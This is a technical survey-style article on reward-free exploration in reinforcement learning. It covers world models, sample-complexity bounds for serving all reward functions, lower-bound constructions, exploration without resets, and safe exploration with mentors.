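# Reward-free exploration and goal-independent world models

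## What it means to explore without a reward

Reward-free exploration is a way of collecting data in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by acting in an environment and observing the results. Normally, the agent has a task from the start, defined by a numerical reward, and looks for experience that will help it increase that reward. In reward-free exploration, the agent gathers experience before it has a task, and must then use that experience for tasks it is given later. It usually does this by learning a world model, which predicts what will happen next given the current situation and an action. If one round of exploration can produce a model good enough for any goal, the agent does not have to return to the environment each time the goal changes.

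The idea of a reusable inner model is older than the computer science research on it. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry a "small-scale model" of reality, on which they can try out actions before taking them. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) open *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* with Craik's proposal and then ask which kinds of experience build such a model. The other half of the problem is how much experience is needed to build one.

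### Environments, policies and rewards

The standard mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. Most of the theory divides experience into episodes, each of which begins in a starting state and lasts a fixed number of steps, called the horizon H.

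A reward function gives every state and action a score, and so defines a task. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected total reward over an episode. A policy is epsilon-optimal if its value is within epsilon of the highest value any policy can achieve.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) note in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that the reward function has no effect on how the environment evolves. The whole subject rests on this fact. Because the transition probabilities stay the same when the task changes, it makes sense to learn them separately from the reward. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, call the environment without its reward a controlled Markov process, and define a world model as any approximation of its transition probabilities with a bounded error.

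Other researchers use the term "world model" more loosely. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) notes that the term is applied to video predictors and even to the implicit predictive structure inside large policies, but it too defines a world model as predicting the next state from a state and an action. By that definition, a program that generates plausible video is a world model only if its output depends correctly on the action.

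Once the transition probabilities are known, finding a good policy is a matter of calculation. The textbook method, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) sets out in full, works backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. At each earlier step h, the best achievable value is

V_h(s) = max over a of [ r_h(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{h+1}(s′) ],

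where the sum runs over possible next states. For a new task the planner puts a new r into the same formula and runs it again. The P does not change.

A learned P is never exact, but the simulation lemma, given in the same monograph, bounds the resulting error. The lemma holds for any policy and any known reward function, scaled so that an episode's total lies between 0 and 1. The policy's real value differs from the value the model predicts by at most the expected discrepancy between the real and modelled transition probabilities at the states and actions the policy visits, summed over the steps of the episode. This sum depends on the policy but not on the reward, so a single model can serve many tasks if the data make it accurate wherever those tasks might send the agent.

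### Explore first, plan afterwards

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) turned this into a precise protocol in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. In the exploration phase, the agent runs K episodes, choosing its own policy for each, and records states and actions but observes no reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer interact with the environment. It receives a reward function and must compute a near-optimal policy from the stored data, then repeats this for each new reward function. Whoever picks the reward functions may inspect the data first and try to pick ones on which the agent will perform poorly. The measure of success is sample complexity, the number of episodes K the agent needs to reach a stated accuracy reliably.

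The motive for exploring without a reward is practical. Engineers often adjust a reward function by trial and error until the system behaves as they want. A learning algorithm that starts over after each adjustment collects a lot of data, some of which it already had. Li and colleagues add the example of recommendation systems, where a user may react long after the recommendation.

*Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) studies a harder variant in which the agent sees only sampled rewards on the transitions it has already collected and has to estimate the rest of the reward function. Estimating rewards for one task takes little data compared with learning the transitions, but the amount adds up over thousands of tasks.

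### A lock with twenty positions

A hypothetical lock with 20 positions and two buttons shows how much the way an agent explores can matter. At each position, one button advances the lock to the next position and the other returns it to the start, which ends the episode. The correct button varies from position to position with no pattern. Pressing the correct button 20 times in a row opens the lock.

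*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* uses a "combination lock" to show that random exploration can be disastrous. If the lock has 20 positions with two choices at each, an agent that chooses at random opens it about once in 2^20 (1,048,576) episodes, and every extra position doubles the wait.

Now suppose the explorer remembers the outcome of every press. In each episode it repeats presses that have worked until it comes to a position with an untried button, and tries that button. There are 20 × 2 = 40 pairs of position and button, and every episode settles at least one of them, so 40 episodes are always enough. (The true worst case is 21, since only 20 of the presses are wrong and each of those needs to end only one episode.)

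The explorer can follow this procedure without knowing that anyone wants the lock open. It builds a table of where each button leads from each position. This table is a complete world model, so a planner can also use it for purposes other than opening the lock. For example, someone who wants the mechanism to advance to position 8 and then fall back can read off seven correct presses followed by a wrong one.

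By contrast, an agent given the task "reach position 8" from the beginning would learn seven correct presses and stop, so it would have no data on the buttons at positions 8 to 20. If its owner then asked it to open the lock without further practice, it would have to guess 13 presses, with one chance in 8,192 of getting them all right. Its data would be good enough for reaching position 8 but would have too little coverage for opening the lock. Coverage is the degree to which a dataset represents the states and actions that some policy could reach.

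The lock is easy to explore for two reasons. First, its outcomes are certain, so one trial is enough to learn what each press does. Where outcomes are random, the explorer must repeat an action many times to estimate its probabilities, and the estimates will still have some error. Second, the lock's 40 entries fit in a table, whereas an agent that sees through a camera will rarely see the same image twice.

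### What narrow data do to a model

Learned world models show the same weakness in practice. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained on expert demonstrations of one task on a different task in the same environment. In the original task, Push-T, the agent pushes a block to a target position. In the new one, Avoid-T, it has to move around while keeping clear of the block. The physics is identical, and each position and each movement is individually familiar from the demonstrations. Even so, a planner's success rate fell from 84.7% on Push-T to 27.3% on Avoid-T when it used LeWorldModel, and from 74% to 11.3% when it used DINO-WM.

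Nam and colleagues attribute this to experts nearly always moving towards the block when they are far from it. The action is then almost predictable from the position, so a model can fit the data well while ignoring the action. Such a model learns what experts do next rather than what the action causes. To check this, they held the state fixed, swapped in different actions, and measured how much the model's internal prediction changed. It changed less where the experts' goal had most constrained their behaviour.

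Some models did well despite narrow data. The Sensorimotor World Model, which has the same basic architecture as LeWorldModel but also trains on recovering the action from two successive states, scored 84.7% on Push-T and 85.3% on Avoid-T. Simple predictors that received the true positions instead of images scored 99% or more on Avoid-T. They did worse on StackT, another variant, where success depends on contact with the block, and the best of them dropped from 92.7% to 70.7%. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that, for a given architecture and computing budget, the diversity of the training data limits how well a model can generalise. The *AnyGoal* results support the importance of data, but a gap of 58 points between two models with the same architecture family and the same demonstrations suggests that the training objective also matters a lot.

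*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem across 31 simulated tasks. The agents used DreamerV3, which trains a policy on episodes generated by its world model. One agent collected its own data as it learned. A second trained on the first agent's complete record and could not act in the environment until the test. Although both learned from the same data, only the first agent reached the goal in a small maze.

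Chen and colleagues argue that a policy trained in imagination drifts towards states where the model is wrongly optimistic. An agent that can act in the environment will visit those states and correct the model, but one that cannot will still have the error when it is tested. An agent in the planning phase of the reward-free protocol cannot collect more data, so the data it already has must be broad enough. Chen and colleagues found that adding exploration data to task data reduced the damage, and they recommend that anyone who records expert demonstrations also record exploration.

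### Good enough for what?

"Good for any goal" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may not carry over to another.

Within a fixed environment, the strictest reading requires the data to support a near-optimal policy for every possible reward function, including one that an adversary devises after seeing the data. Theorists usually use "reward-free exploration" in this sense. Jin and colleagues proved that it is attainable in finite environments. *World Action Planner* (2026), a paper on robot decision-making, uses their theorem to show that the error bound for a planner with a learned model need not grow with the number of tasks.

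Often only a limited list of tasks matters. Li and colleagues call this setting reward-agnostic exploration: the reward functions are fixed independently of the data, there are not too many of them, and the agent sees none of them while exploring. The requirement is weaker because nobody can aim a reward at the places where the data happen to be thin. (Zhang and colleagues' "task-agnostic" setting, with its N tasks, is of this kind, but the phrase also serves as an umbrella term for any exploration that makes no use of the later task.)

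Experiments nearly always test a short list of tasks. Keller and colleagues, for instance, let agents explore with a simulated two-legged walker and then tested the resulting models on standing, walking and running. Such a test is zero-shot if the agent has no further interaction for the new task, as in the planning phase above, and measures few-shot adaptation if the agent first gets a limited amount of practice at it. Good scores on these three tasks are encouraging, but they cannot establish that the model would work for every reward function.

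Another demand is that an agent should be able to use its model to answer questions about an environment that has changed. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, give the example of a cook who knows a kitchen well. The cook can plan recipes, judge how the contents of a covered pot are coming along, and notice and adapt when somebody moves the knives to another drawer. In their test, an agent explores without reward and is then placed in an altered version of the environment, with an explicit objective that it can meet only by knowing how the original worked. They object that earlier two-phase benchmarks use the same environment for exploration and testing, and so don't include questions of this kind.

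Data that are sufficient for planning under every reward function can still be inadequate if the environment changes. Jin and colleagues' guarantee allows the agent to neglect states that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability. In one of their illustrations, even the best policy reaches a particular state only one time in a million. Such a state can add almost nothing to any policy's expected reward, so leaving it out of the model is harmless. But if the environment later changes and the state becomes common, the model will have no information about it.

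### The explorer still has goals

Reward-free explorers that work still pursue something. An agent with nothing to maximise has no grounds for preferring one action to another, and the nearest example is the random button-presser, who needs a million episodes. Jin and colleagues' algorithm takes each state in turn, sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at a given step and 0 otherwise, and runs an ordinary reinforcement learning method on each of these tasks. It then gathers its dataset with the policies it has learned. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm sets the task reward to zero but adds a bonus for each state and action that shrinks as visits increase, and it chooses actions to maximise the total bonus. Keller and colleagues compare 24 intrinsic rewards, which are scores that an agent computes for itself from quantities such as surprise or novelty.

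A goal-independent model, which can serve whatever goal it is later given, is different from a goal-free process. Most of the evidence concerns the model. Keller and colleagues designed their comparison to separate the two. The intrinsic reward steers the agent's actions but sends no training signal to the world model, so it can affect the model only through the experience it leads the agent to collect.

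Pursuing goals can even be a route to a goal-independent model, provided there are enough of them. Richens and colleagues proved that any agent competent at a sufficiently varied set of goals must already contain a world model, in the sense that an outside observer could work out the transition probabilities from its choices alone. They assume a finite, fully observed environment in which every state is reachable from every other. If the agent can handle sequences of up to n sub-goals, and its chance of success is never less than a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible, the error in each recovered probability P is at most

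√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If an agent achieves sequences of 101 sub-goals at 90% of the best possible success rate, we can use its choices to estimate a transition probability of one half to within about 0.075. An agent that is competent only at goals one step ahead need not contain a model of the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues show that even when such an agent is optimal at every one-step goal, its choices put no useful bound on those probabilities.

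## Finite environments, where one dataset can serve every reward

The exploration algorithm of Jin and colleagues also pursues many goals, and it comes with a guarantee that covers every reward function at once.

The guarantee applies to an environment with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The transition probabilities may differ between the first step and the tenth, but they must be the same in every episode. Each step pays a reward between 0 and 1, so a whole episode pays at most H. With probability at least 1 − p, the algorithm can produce epsilon-optimal policies for any number of reward functions after a number of exploration episodes no greater than

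c · [ H^5 S^2 A ι / ε^2 + S^4 A H^7 ι^3 / ε ].

Here c is a fixed constant and ι is log(SAH / (pε)), which grows very slowly. The number of reward functions does not appear in the formula, so the agent never needs more data, even if an adversary keeps choosing harder reward functions after studying the agent's policies for earlier ones.

Jin and colleagues summarise the number of episodes required as about H^5 S^2 A / ε^2 and treat the second term as lower-order. This is correct as ε approaches zero, but the second term is smaller than the first only when ε is below 1/(S^2 H^2 ι^2). For an environment with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, with ε set to 1 (a tenth of the maximum total reward per episode), the first term is 20 million episodes and the second is 200 billion, leaving out c and the logarithms. With p at 0.1, the first term becomes the larger one only when ε falls to about 2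 × 10^-7. An actual run might need far fewer episodes than the theorem requires for its guarantee. The theorem is more useful for showing how the required number of episodes grows than for estimating how many an experiment will need.

### Learning to reach every state

The reward described earlier is 1 for being in a chosen state s at a chosen step h and 0 otherwise, so a policy's expected reward is its probability of being in s at step h. The best policy is the one most likely to be in s at that step. To look for it, the algorithm runs EULER, a reinforcement learning method that Andrea Zanette and Emma Brunskill published in 2019, for a fixed number of episodes. It keeps every policy that EULER tried.

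The algorithm then changes these policies only at state s and step h, where the agent now picks an action uniformly at random, because planning will require data on what every action does there. It repeats this for each combination of state and step (100 in the example above) and pools all the policies.

The algorithm then collects the dataset. For each new episode, it draws a policy at random from the pool, follows that policy to the end and records what happens. The episodes used for training EULER do not go into the dataset. Leaving them out makes the recorded episodes independent draws from a single distribution, which the proof relies on.

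The model comes from counting transitions in the data. If the data contain 50 cases of an action in state s at step h, and 30 of them led to s′, the estimated transition probability is 0.6. Given a reward function, any standard planner can compute a policy from these estimates. Jin and colleagues analyse two planners, the backward calculation described earlier and natural policy gradient, which improves a policy through many small adjustments.

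The choice of EULER matters because some states are hard to reach. Suppose that even the best policy reaches a state in only one episode in a thousand. Finding a policy within 0.01 of the best is then no help, because a policy that never reaches the state also qualifies. The algorithm needs policies that reach the state at least half as often as the best one does. An ordinary error bound falls with the square root of the number of episodes, so meeting this requirement would take a number of episodes proportional to 1,000 squared. EULER's error bound also shrinks when the best achievable reward is small, which reduces the number of episodes to one proportional to 1,000.

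### States the explorer can ignore

No method can learn about a state it cannot reach, so Jin and colleagues require the explorer to cover only "δ-significant" states. A state is δ-significant at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ.

The one-in-a-million state mentioned earlier is s2 in their five-state illustration. The agent starts in s0 and has two actions, which lead to other states with fixed probabilities. It then stays where it lands until the episode ends. The second action gives the best chance of reaching s2, with probability 10^-6, and neither action leads to s4. If δ is 10^-5, then s2 and s4 are insignificant, and s1 and s3 are significant.

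Ignoring s2 is safe because it can add very little to any policy's value. Even if a reward function gave the maximum reward for every step spent in s2, a ten-step episode would gain less than 0.00001 in expected reward.

Losses from many such states could add up, so the threshold has to fall as the environment grows. At each of H steps, the agent might be in any of up to S insignificant states, each with probability below δ, and a mistake there loses at most H in reward. The total loss is therefore at most H^2 S δ. Jin and colleagues set δ to ε/(2SH^2), which limits the loss to ε/2. In the example with 10 states and 10 steps, the explorer can ignore any state that no policy reaches more than once in 2,000 episodes. Some earlier methods had to assume that every state was reachable with substantial probability.

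The dataset satisfies a coverage condition on the significant states. For any policy, any action a and any significant state s at step h, the probability that the policy is in s at that step and takes action a is at most 2SAH times the probability that an episode in the dataset does the same.

In 2SAH, the 2 appears because EULER's policies reach the state at least half as often as any policy could, the A because the agent picks its action there at random, and the SH because the pool divides its episodes among SH targets. In the example, 2SAH is 400. If some policy would reach s and take action a in 40% of episodes, at least about one in a thousand recorded episodes should show the result. States that are harder to reach get fewer visits, but errors in them also do less damage.

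### Why the same data work for every reward

The main step of the proof is to show that, with probability at least 1 − p, the learned model's value estimates are within ε of the real values for all policies and reward functions simultaneously. Whether this holds depends only on the data, so when it does, even an adversary who inspects the data before choosing a reward function cannot make the error exceed ε.

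Jin and colleagues prove the claim by adding up the model's errors along the policy's path, as in the simulation lemma, but they measure each error by how much it changes the expected value of the next state. Insignificant states contribute at most ε/2 in total, as above.

For the significant states, the proof first shows that the average squared error on the data from N recorded episodes is at most about H^2 S / N. The factor S appears because the reward isn't known in advance, so the bound must hold for every possible way of assigning values to the S states. The number of possible assignments grows exponentially with S, and the bound depends on the logarithm of that number.

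A new policy may visit some states and actions more often than they appear in the data, but at most 2SAH times as often. Its average squared error is therefore at most about SAH × H^2 S / N, or S^2 A H^3 / N, ignoring constants and logarithms. Taking the square root and adding up H steps gives √(H^5 S^2 A / N). This falls to ε when N is about H^5 S^2 A / ε^2, which is the first term of the theorem. The second term is the number of episodes needed to learn to reach the states, which takes SH separate runs of EULER with about S^3 A H^6 / ε episodes each.

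Planning with such a model produces a good policy. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the best policy for some new reward function earns 8.0. That policy's value in the model is at least 7.9. A planner that gets within 0.1 of the best value in the model will therefore return a policy whose value in the model is at least 7.8. This estimate may be 0.1 too high, so the policy's real value is at least 7.7. The total loss is at most two evaluation errors plus one optimisation error, or 3ε. Running the algorithm with ε/3 in place of ε reduces this to ε and changes only the constants. Jin and colleagues also proved that the S^2 is unavoidable if the data must serve every reward, and *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) builds on the construction in their proof.

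The argument allows the model to be completely wrong about s2, as long as it is accurate enough elsewhere to predict how well policies will do *from the usual starting state*. If a later task started the agent in s2, the theorem's guarantee would not apply. A model can therefore support a near-optimal plan for every reward and still fail Richens and colleagues' stricter definition of a world model because of its errors at the insignificant states.

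### Two earlier ways to cover the states

Jin and colleagues compare their algorithm with two older ideas. One is RMAX, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002. It counts a state as known once the agent has tried every action there a set number of times. It plans as if every unknown state gave the maximum reward, so the agent keeps heading for unknown states. To make a reward-free version, Jin and colleagues set the reward in known states to zero, so the agent's only incentive is to reach states where it has little data.

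This does cover the environment, because each visit to an unknown state brings that state closer to being known, so the agent can have a good chance of finding one in only a limited number of episodes. But the number of episodes in the guarantee grows as H^11 S^2 A / (ε^3 p). The dependence on S is no worse than in the first term of the newer theorem, though halving ε multiplies the number of episodes by eight instead of four, and cutting the risk of failure, p, from 10% to 1% multiplies it by ten. In the newer theorem, the risk of failure appears only inside a logarithm.

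The other idea is to spread the agent's visits as evenly as possible. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) measures evenness by entropy, which is highest when the agent spends equal time in every state. Its algorithm keeps a mixture of policies and, each round, estimates how often the mixture visits each state. It then sets a high reward for rarely visited states, finds a policy that does well on that reward and adds it to the mixture with a small weight. After enough rounds, the entropy of the mixture's visits is within a chosen error of the highest that any policy can achieve.

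Jin and colleagues note that exact optimisation would give coverage similar to their own, but the remaining error causes a problem. Their calculation uses a closely related objective, the average over all S states of the logarithm of how often the agent visits each one. Because this is an average, a policy can visit one state less than 1/(4S) as often as another policy would and lose only about 1/S on the objective. To rule that out, the error has to be as small as 1/S. The data requirement that Jin and colleagues take from the 2018 paper grows as S^2 / error^3, so with an error of 1/S it grows as S^5. For 10 states, S^5 is 100,000, while S^2 is 100.

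Jin and colleagues say only that S^5 is sufficient, and that a sharper analysis may lower it. However, the calculation leaves out a second term in Hazan and colleagues' bound for entropy, S^3 / error^6, which would grow as S^9 at the same error. The comparison is also a little unfair to the older method, since Hazan and colleagues set out to find an exploratory policy and did not analyse how well one could plan with its data.

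### What happens without restarts

Counting transitions works only if the agent can tell when it has returned to the same state. With camera images, S is so large that a bound containing S^2 is useless, and if two different states look the same, the agent counts them as one. The environment must also behave the same way during exploration and afterwards. If a robot explored with a new motor, the guarantee would no longer hold once the motor had worn down.

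The easiest assumption to overlook is that the agent restarts after every episode, whatever it has done. *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs* (2020) contrasts this automatic reset with environments where a learner may get stuck and never return to its starting state. Hazan and colleagues also let their agent reset.

Without restarts, the agent in the five-state example would take one action, see one outcome and learn nothing more, because every state except s0 is a dead end. The twenty-position lock would also need restarts if a wrong press jammed it permanently, because an explorer would discover about one correct press, on average, before the jam.

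Physical systems have many dead ends. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a robot arm that pushes an object out of reach. Exploration theory without restarts usually excludes such cases by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that authors present this assumption as a harmless technicality, and *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) likewise says that it rarely holds in practice.

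Where it does hold, the agent can explore without restarts. In *A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning*, Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that uses optimistic estimates to plan a short route to any state that still lacks data. On arrival, it takes an action it has not yet tried often enough. When it needs a lot of data, it takes at most about D steps per sample, where D, the diameter, is the expected length of the quickest route between the two states furthest apart.

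From this data, the agent can compute a near-optimal policy for reaching any goal state under any assignment of costs to the steps (with some qualifications if steps can be free). The leading term in the number of exploration steps contains D^4 / ε^2. If any state cannot be reached from another, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Tarbouriech and colleagues say that this kind of guarantee requires a finite D, but they also offer a version that covers only states within a chosen distance, much as Jin and colleagues leave out insignificant states.

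Progress beyond this case has been slow even for a single known task. *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal, 2026) gave the first finite-sample guarantees from one unbroken run in "weakly communicating" environments. These may contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does, but the agent cannot get trapped by a bad choice.

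### Curiosity in an environment with traps

Traps create a more basic problem than a shortage of data. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem with two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent doesn't know which is which and can choose only once, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. The problem is just as bad for a reward-free explorer, because whichever action it picks, it will never see where the other leads.

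Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a more general result about agents that do receive rewards and never restart. It needs three definitions:

- An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the gap between the value of its policy and the best value achievable from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1.
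- The *No Heaven Assumption* says that in the true environment no sequence of actions has a value approaching the maximum, which would mean near-maximal reward forever.
- An event is *accessible infinitely often* if there is a computable policy, a recognisable type of situation that keeps recurring forever, a fixed number of steps and a fixed positive probability, such that following the policy for that many steps from that situation causes the event with at least that probability. Otherwise the event "becomes inaccessible".

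The theorem is that if the true environment satisfies the No Heaven Assumption and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event, with probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The title refers to the case where the event is the agent's own destruction, so the agent either is destroyed or permanently loses any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation because a real-world agent could lose that opportunity only by losing a great many ordinary abilities too.

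A second theorem covers weakly asymptotically optimal agents, for which the gap need only vanish on average over time. Under the same assumption, every event either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible. An event stops being regularly accessible when no suitable situation takes up a positive share of the agent's time in the long run.

The proof relies on the agent having to keep trying everything, because it must eventually do well in every computable environment. If it gave up on some course of action after a hundred attempts, it could be in an environment that matches everything it has seen so far but in which attempt 101 would bring maximal reward forever. So it has to keep trying, and if each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying it, one of them eventually will.

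The theorem does not strictly apply to Jin and colleagues' explorer, which runs for a limited time, receives no reward and can restart. But reward-free exploration creates a similar pressure to try dangerous actions. If the data must serve every reward function, the explorer cannot skip an action in a significant state just because it looks dangerous, since a later reward might depend on what that action does. If the action proves disastrous, an explorer that can restart loses the rest of that episode, while one that cannot may lose everything it could have learned afterwards.

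Researchers have therefore worked on agents that don't try everything. Moldovan and Abbeel limit exploration to policies that would let the agent, if recalled, return to its starting point with a chosen probability. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general, so they use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently but that may rule out some safe exploration. In their experiments, including one on a simulated Martian landscape, their method explored better than standard ones.

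Another approach is to leave exploration to a mentor. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by handing control to a mentor. They proved that it does so less and less often, and in the long run does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps, while Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and earned more than the mentor or any of the three. However, Mentee's guarantee would hold even if it had fallen into a trap, because the mentor could do no better from there. Plaut and colleagues later compared an agent with a mentor that starts in the same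 state but then acts separately, so a trap that only the agent falls into counts against it. They proved that the agent's average shortfall per step still shrinks to zero, as does the rate at which it asks for help, assuming, among other things, that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones.

Each of these agents has a reward from the start and is guaranteed to do about as well as its mentor on that reward. Neither learns a model for every goal. An agent that avoids a trap collects no data from inside it, so its model may be useless for a later task that requires entering the trap, such as shutting down a machine that nobody can restart.

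## What it costs not to know the goal in advance

An agent that knows its reward in advance can need much less data than one whose data must serve every reward. Suppose an environment has 1,000 states (S), 10 actions (A) and episodes of 20 steps (H), and the allowed error ε is 0.2, or 1% of the maximum total reward per episode. In the worst case, learning for one known reward takes about S A H^3 / ε^2 episodes, or 2 billion. Learning for all rewards takes about S^2 A H^3 / ε^2, or 2 trillion. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so their ratio is more informative than either figure alone.

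Exploring without seeing the reward can take S times as many samples as exploring with a known reward, where S is the number of states. This factor arises when someone may choose the reward after looking at the data. If the choice of reward does not depend on the data and ε is small enough, an agent can explore without seeing the reward using almost no extra samples.

### Rewards that exploit chance errors

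Suppose one action leads to 1,000 end states, each with probability 0.001, and the agent tries it 100,000 times. Each end state should come up 100 times, give or take 10. If someone had chosen 500 of the end states beforehand and given each a reward of 1, the agent would estimate the action's value at about 0.5, with a typical error of 0.0016, because the states that came up too often and those that came up too rarely would mostly cancel out.

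Someone who chooses the reward after seeing the counts can reward exactly the end states that came up more often than expected. The errors then all add up in the same direction, and the action's estimated value is about 0.04 too high, 25 times the typical error for the first reward. If another action is actually better by 0.02 under the new reward, the planner will pick the wrong one.

With n tries and S end states, the typical error for a reward chosen before seeing the data shrinks as 1/√n. The error for the worst possible reward shrinks as √(S/n), so making it equally small takes about S times as much data. For a list of M rewards, also chosen beforehand, the worst error is about √(log M / n), so the data needed grows with log M until log M reaches S. Beyond that point, covering the list takes as much data as covering all possible rewards.

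### Hidden patterns at the bottom of a tree

Jin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid the extra factor of S. The basic piece of their construction is a starting state that leads to 2n end states, where the agent then stays. Every action leads to each end state with probability close to 1/(2n), but each action has a hidden pattern that makes half of the end states slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely.

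The learner has to supply a near-optimal policy for every reward on the end states. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, construct a set of rewards for which these policies together reveal every action's pattern. Each reward combines a guess about one action's pattern with a guess about a rival action's pattern. It is slightly higher in the end states that the first guessed pattern favours, with a bonus half as large in those that the second favours. The first action is the best choice whenever the first guess is right, but the rival does better if the first guess is wrong and the second is right. The policies therefore show which guesses about each action are right.

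The number of clearly different patterns grows exponentially with n, so identifying one takes information proportional to n, and identifying the patterns of all A actions takes information proportional to nA. One episode provides only about ε^2, because the probabilities are so nearly equal, so the learner needs about nA / ε^2 episodes. Jin and colleagues point out that this is an unusual source for a factor of S. In most such proofs, the factor comes from the number of states whose transitions the learner must estimate. Here the learner must estimate the transitions of only one state, and the factor comes from the number of states it leads to.

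To get the second factor of S, the construction puts n copies of the basic piece at the bottom of a binary tree, all leading to the same 2n end states. The agent can reach any copy by a known series of left and right turns. The whole environment has fewer than 4n states, so 1,000 states leave room for 128 copies and 256 end states. Each copy has its own hidden patterns and an episode passes through only one copy, so the agent must study each copy separately. It cannot skip any, because some reward functions give 1 for visiting a particular copy, and a near-optimal policy must then go there and choose a good action.

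The end states also give reward at every remaining step, so a poor choice can lose the agent up to H times as much reward. The learner therefore has to detect differences H times smaller. The total is S^2 A H^2 / ε^2.

The transition probabilities in this construction are the same at every step, but Jin and colleagues' upper bound allows them to change between steps. Li and colleagues conjectured that such changes make the true requirement H times larger. Oran Ridel and Alon Cohen proved this in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (February 2026). They let the agent wait at the top of the tree and gave each copy different patterns for different arrival times, so n copies become about nH/4 separate problems. Under some rewards, the agent does best by waiting until a particular step and then going to a particular copy, and a policy that leaves at any other time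 loses at least 1.

The lower bound, S^2 A H^3 / ε^2, holds for ε up to 0.2, or up to H/48 if that is smaller. The 1,000-state example is exactly at this limit, but it may not be large enough in other respects, because the proof leaves a constant unspecified. If the rules are the same at every step, an algorithm that Zihan Zhang and colleagues published in 2021 needs only H^2 instead of H^3. That would reduce the 2 trillion episodes to 100 billion, but the factor of S would remain.

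### How close the upper bounds have come

The leading term of Jin and colleagues' upper bound for all rewards contains H^5. In 2021 Emilie Kaufmann and colleagues reduced this to H^4, and Pierre Ménard and colleagues reduced it to H^3. Ridel and Cohen's lower bound shows that H^3 is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors.

Jin and colleagues left open whether the number of episodes could grow only linearly with S when the reward is fixed in advance but hidden during exploration. Zhang and colleagues showed within months that it could. Their agent needs about S A H^5 log N / ε^2 episodes for N hidden tasks. For one task, this matches the bound for the version of their algorithm that is given the reward, which suggested to them that pursuing the reward does not necessarily speed up learning.

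Li and colleagues then reduced H^5 to H^3 for reward lists whose length is at most polynomial in S, A and H. This matches the lower bound for a single known reward, which Omar Darwiche Domingues and colleagues proved in 2021. Chen and Zhang extended MVP, an algorithm for one known reward, to a list that the agent knows before it explores.

The table below compares the guarantees, leaving out constants and other logarithms. The last column is for the 1,000-state example, with M = 1,000,000.

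| Rewards to serve | Source | Episodes that are enough | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, known | MVP | S A H^3 / ε^2 | 2 × 10^9 |
| M, known | Chen and Zhang | S A H^3 log M / ε^2 | 3 × 10^10 |
| M, hidden | Zhang and colleagues | S A H^5 log M / ε^2 | 1 × 10^13 |
| M, hidden | Li and colleagues | S A H^3 / ε^2 + S^4 A^4 H^6 / ε | 3 × 10^24 |
| M, hidden | Ridel and Cohen | S A H^3 / ε^2 + S^2 A H^4 / ε | 8 × 10^12 |
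| All | Jin and colleagues | S^2 A H^5 / ε^2 + S^4 A H^7 / ε | 6 × 10^22 |
| All | Kaufmann and colleagues | S^2 A H^4 / ε^2 | 4 × 10^13 |
| All | Ménard and colleagues | S^2 A H^3 / ε^2 | 2 × 10^12 |

In the example, the second terms are larger than the leading terms unless ε is very small. Li and colleagues state that their result requires a sufficiently small ε. Their leading term is only 2 billion, but it exceeds their second term only when ε is below about 10^-16. Ridel and Cohen's second term is much smaller, but ε would still have to be below 0.00005 for their leading term to exceed it.

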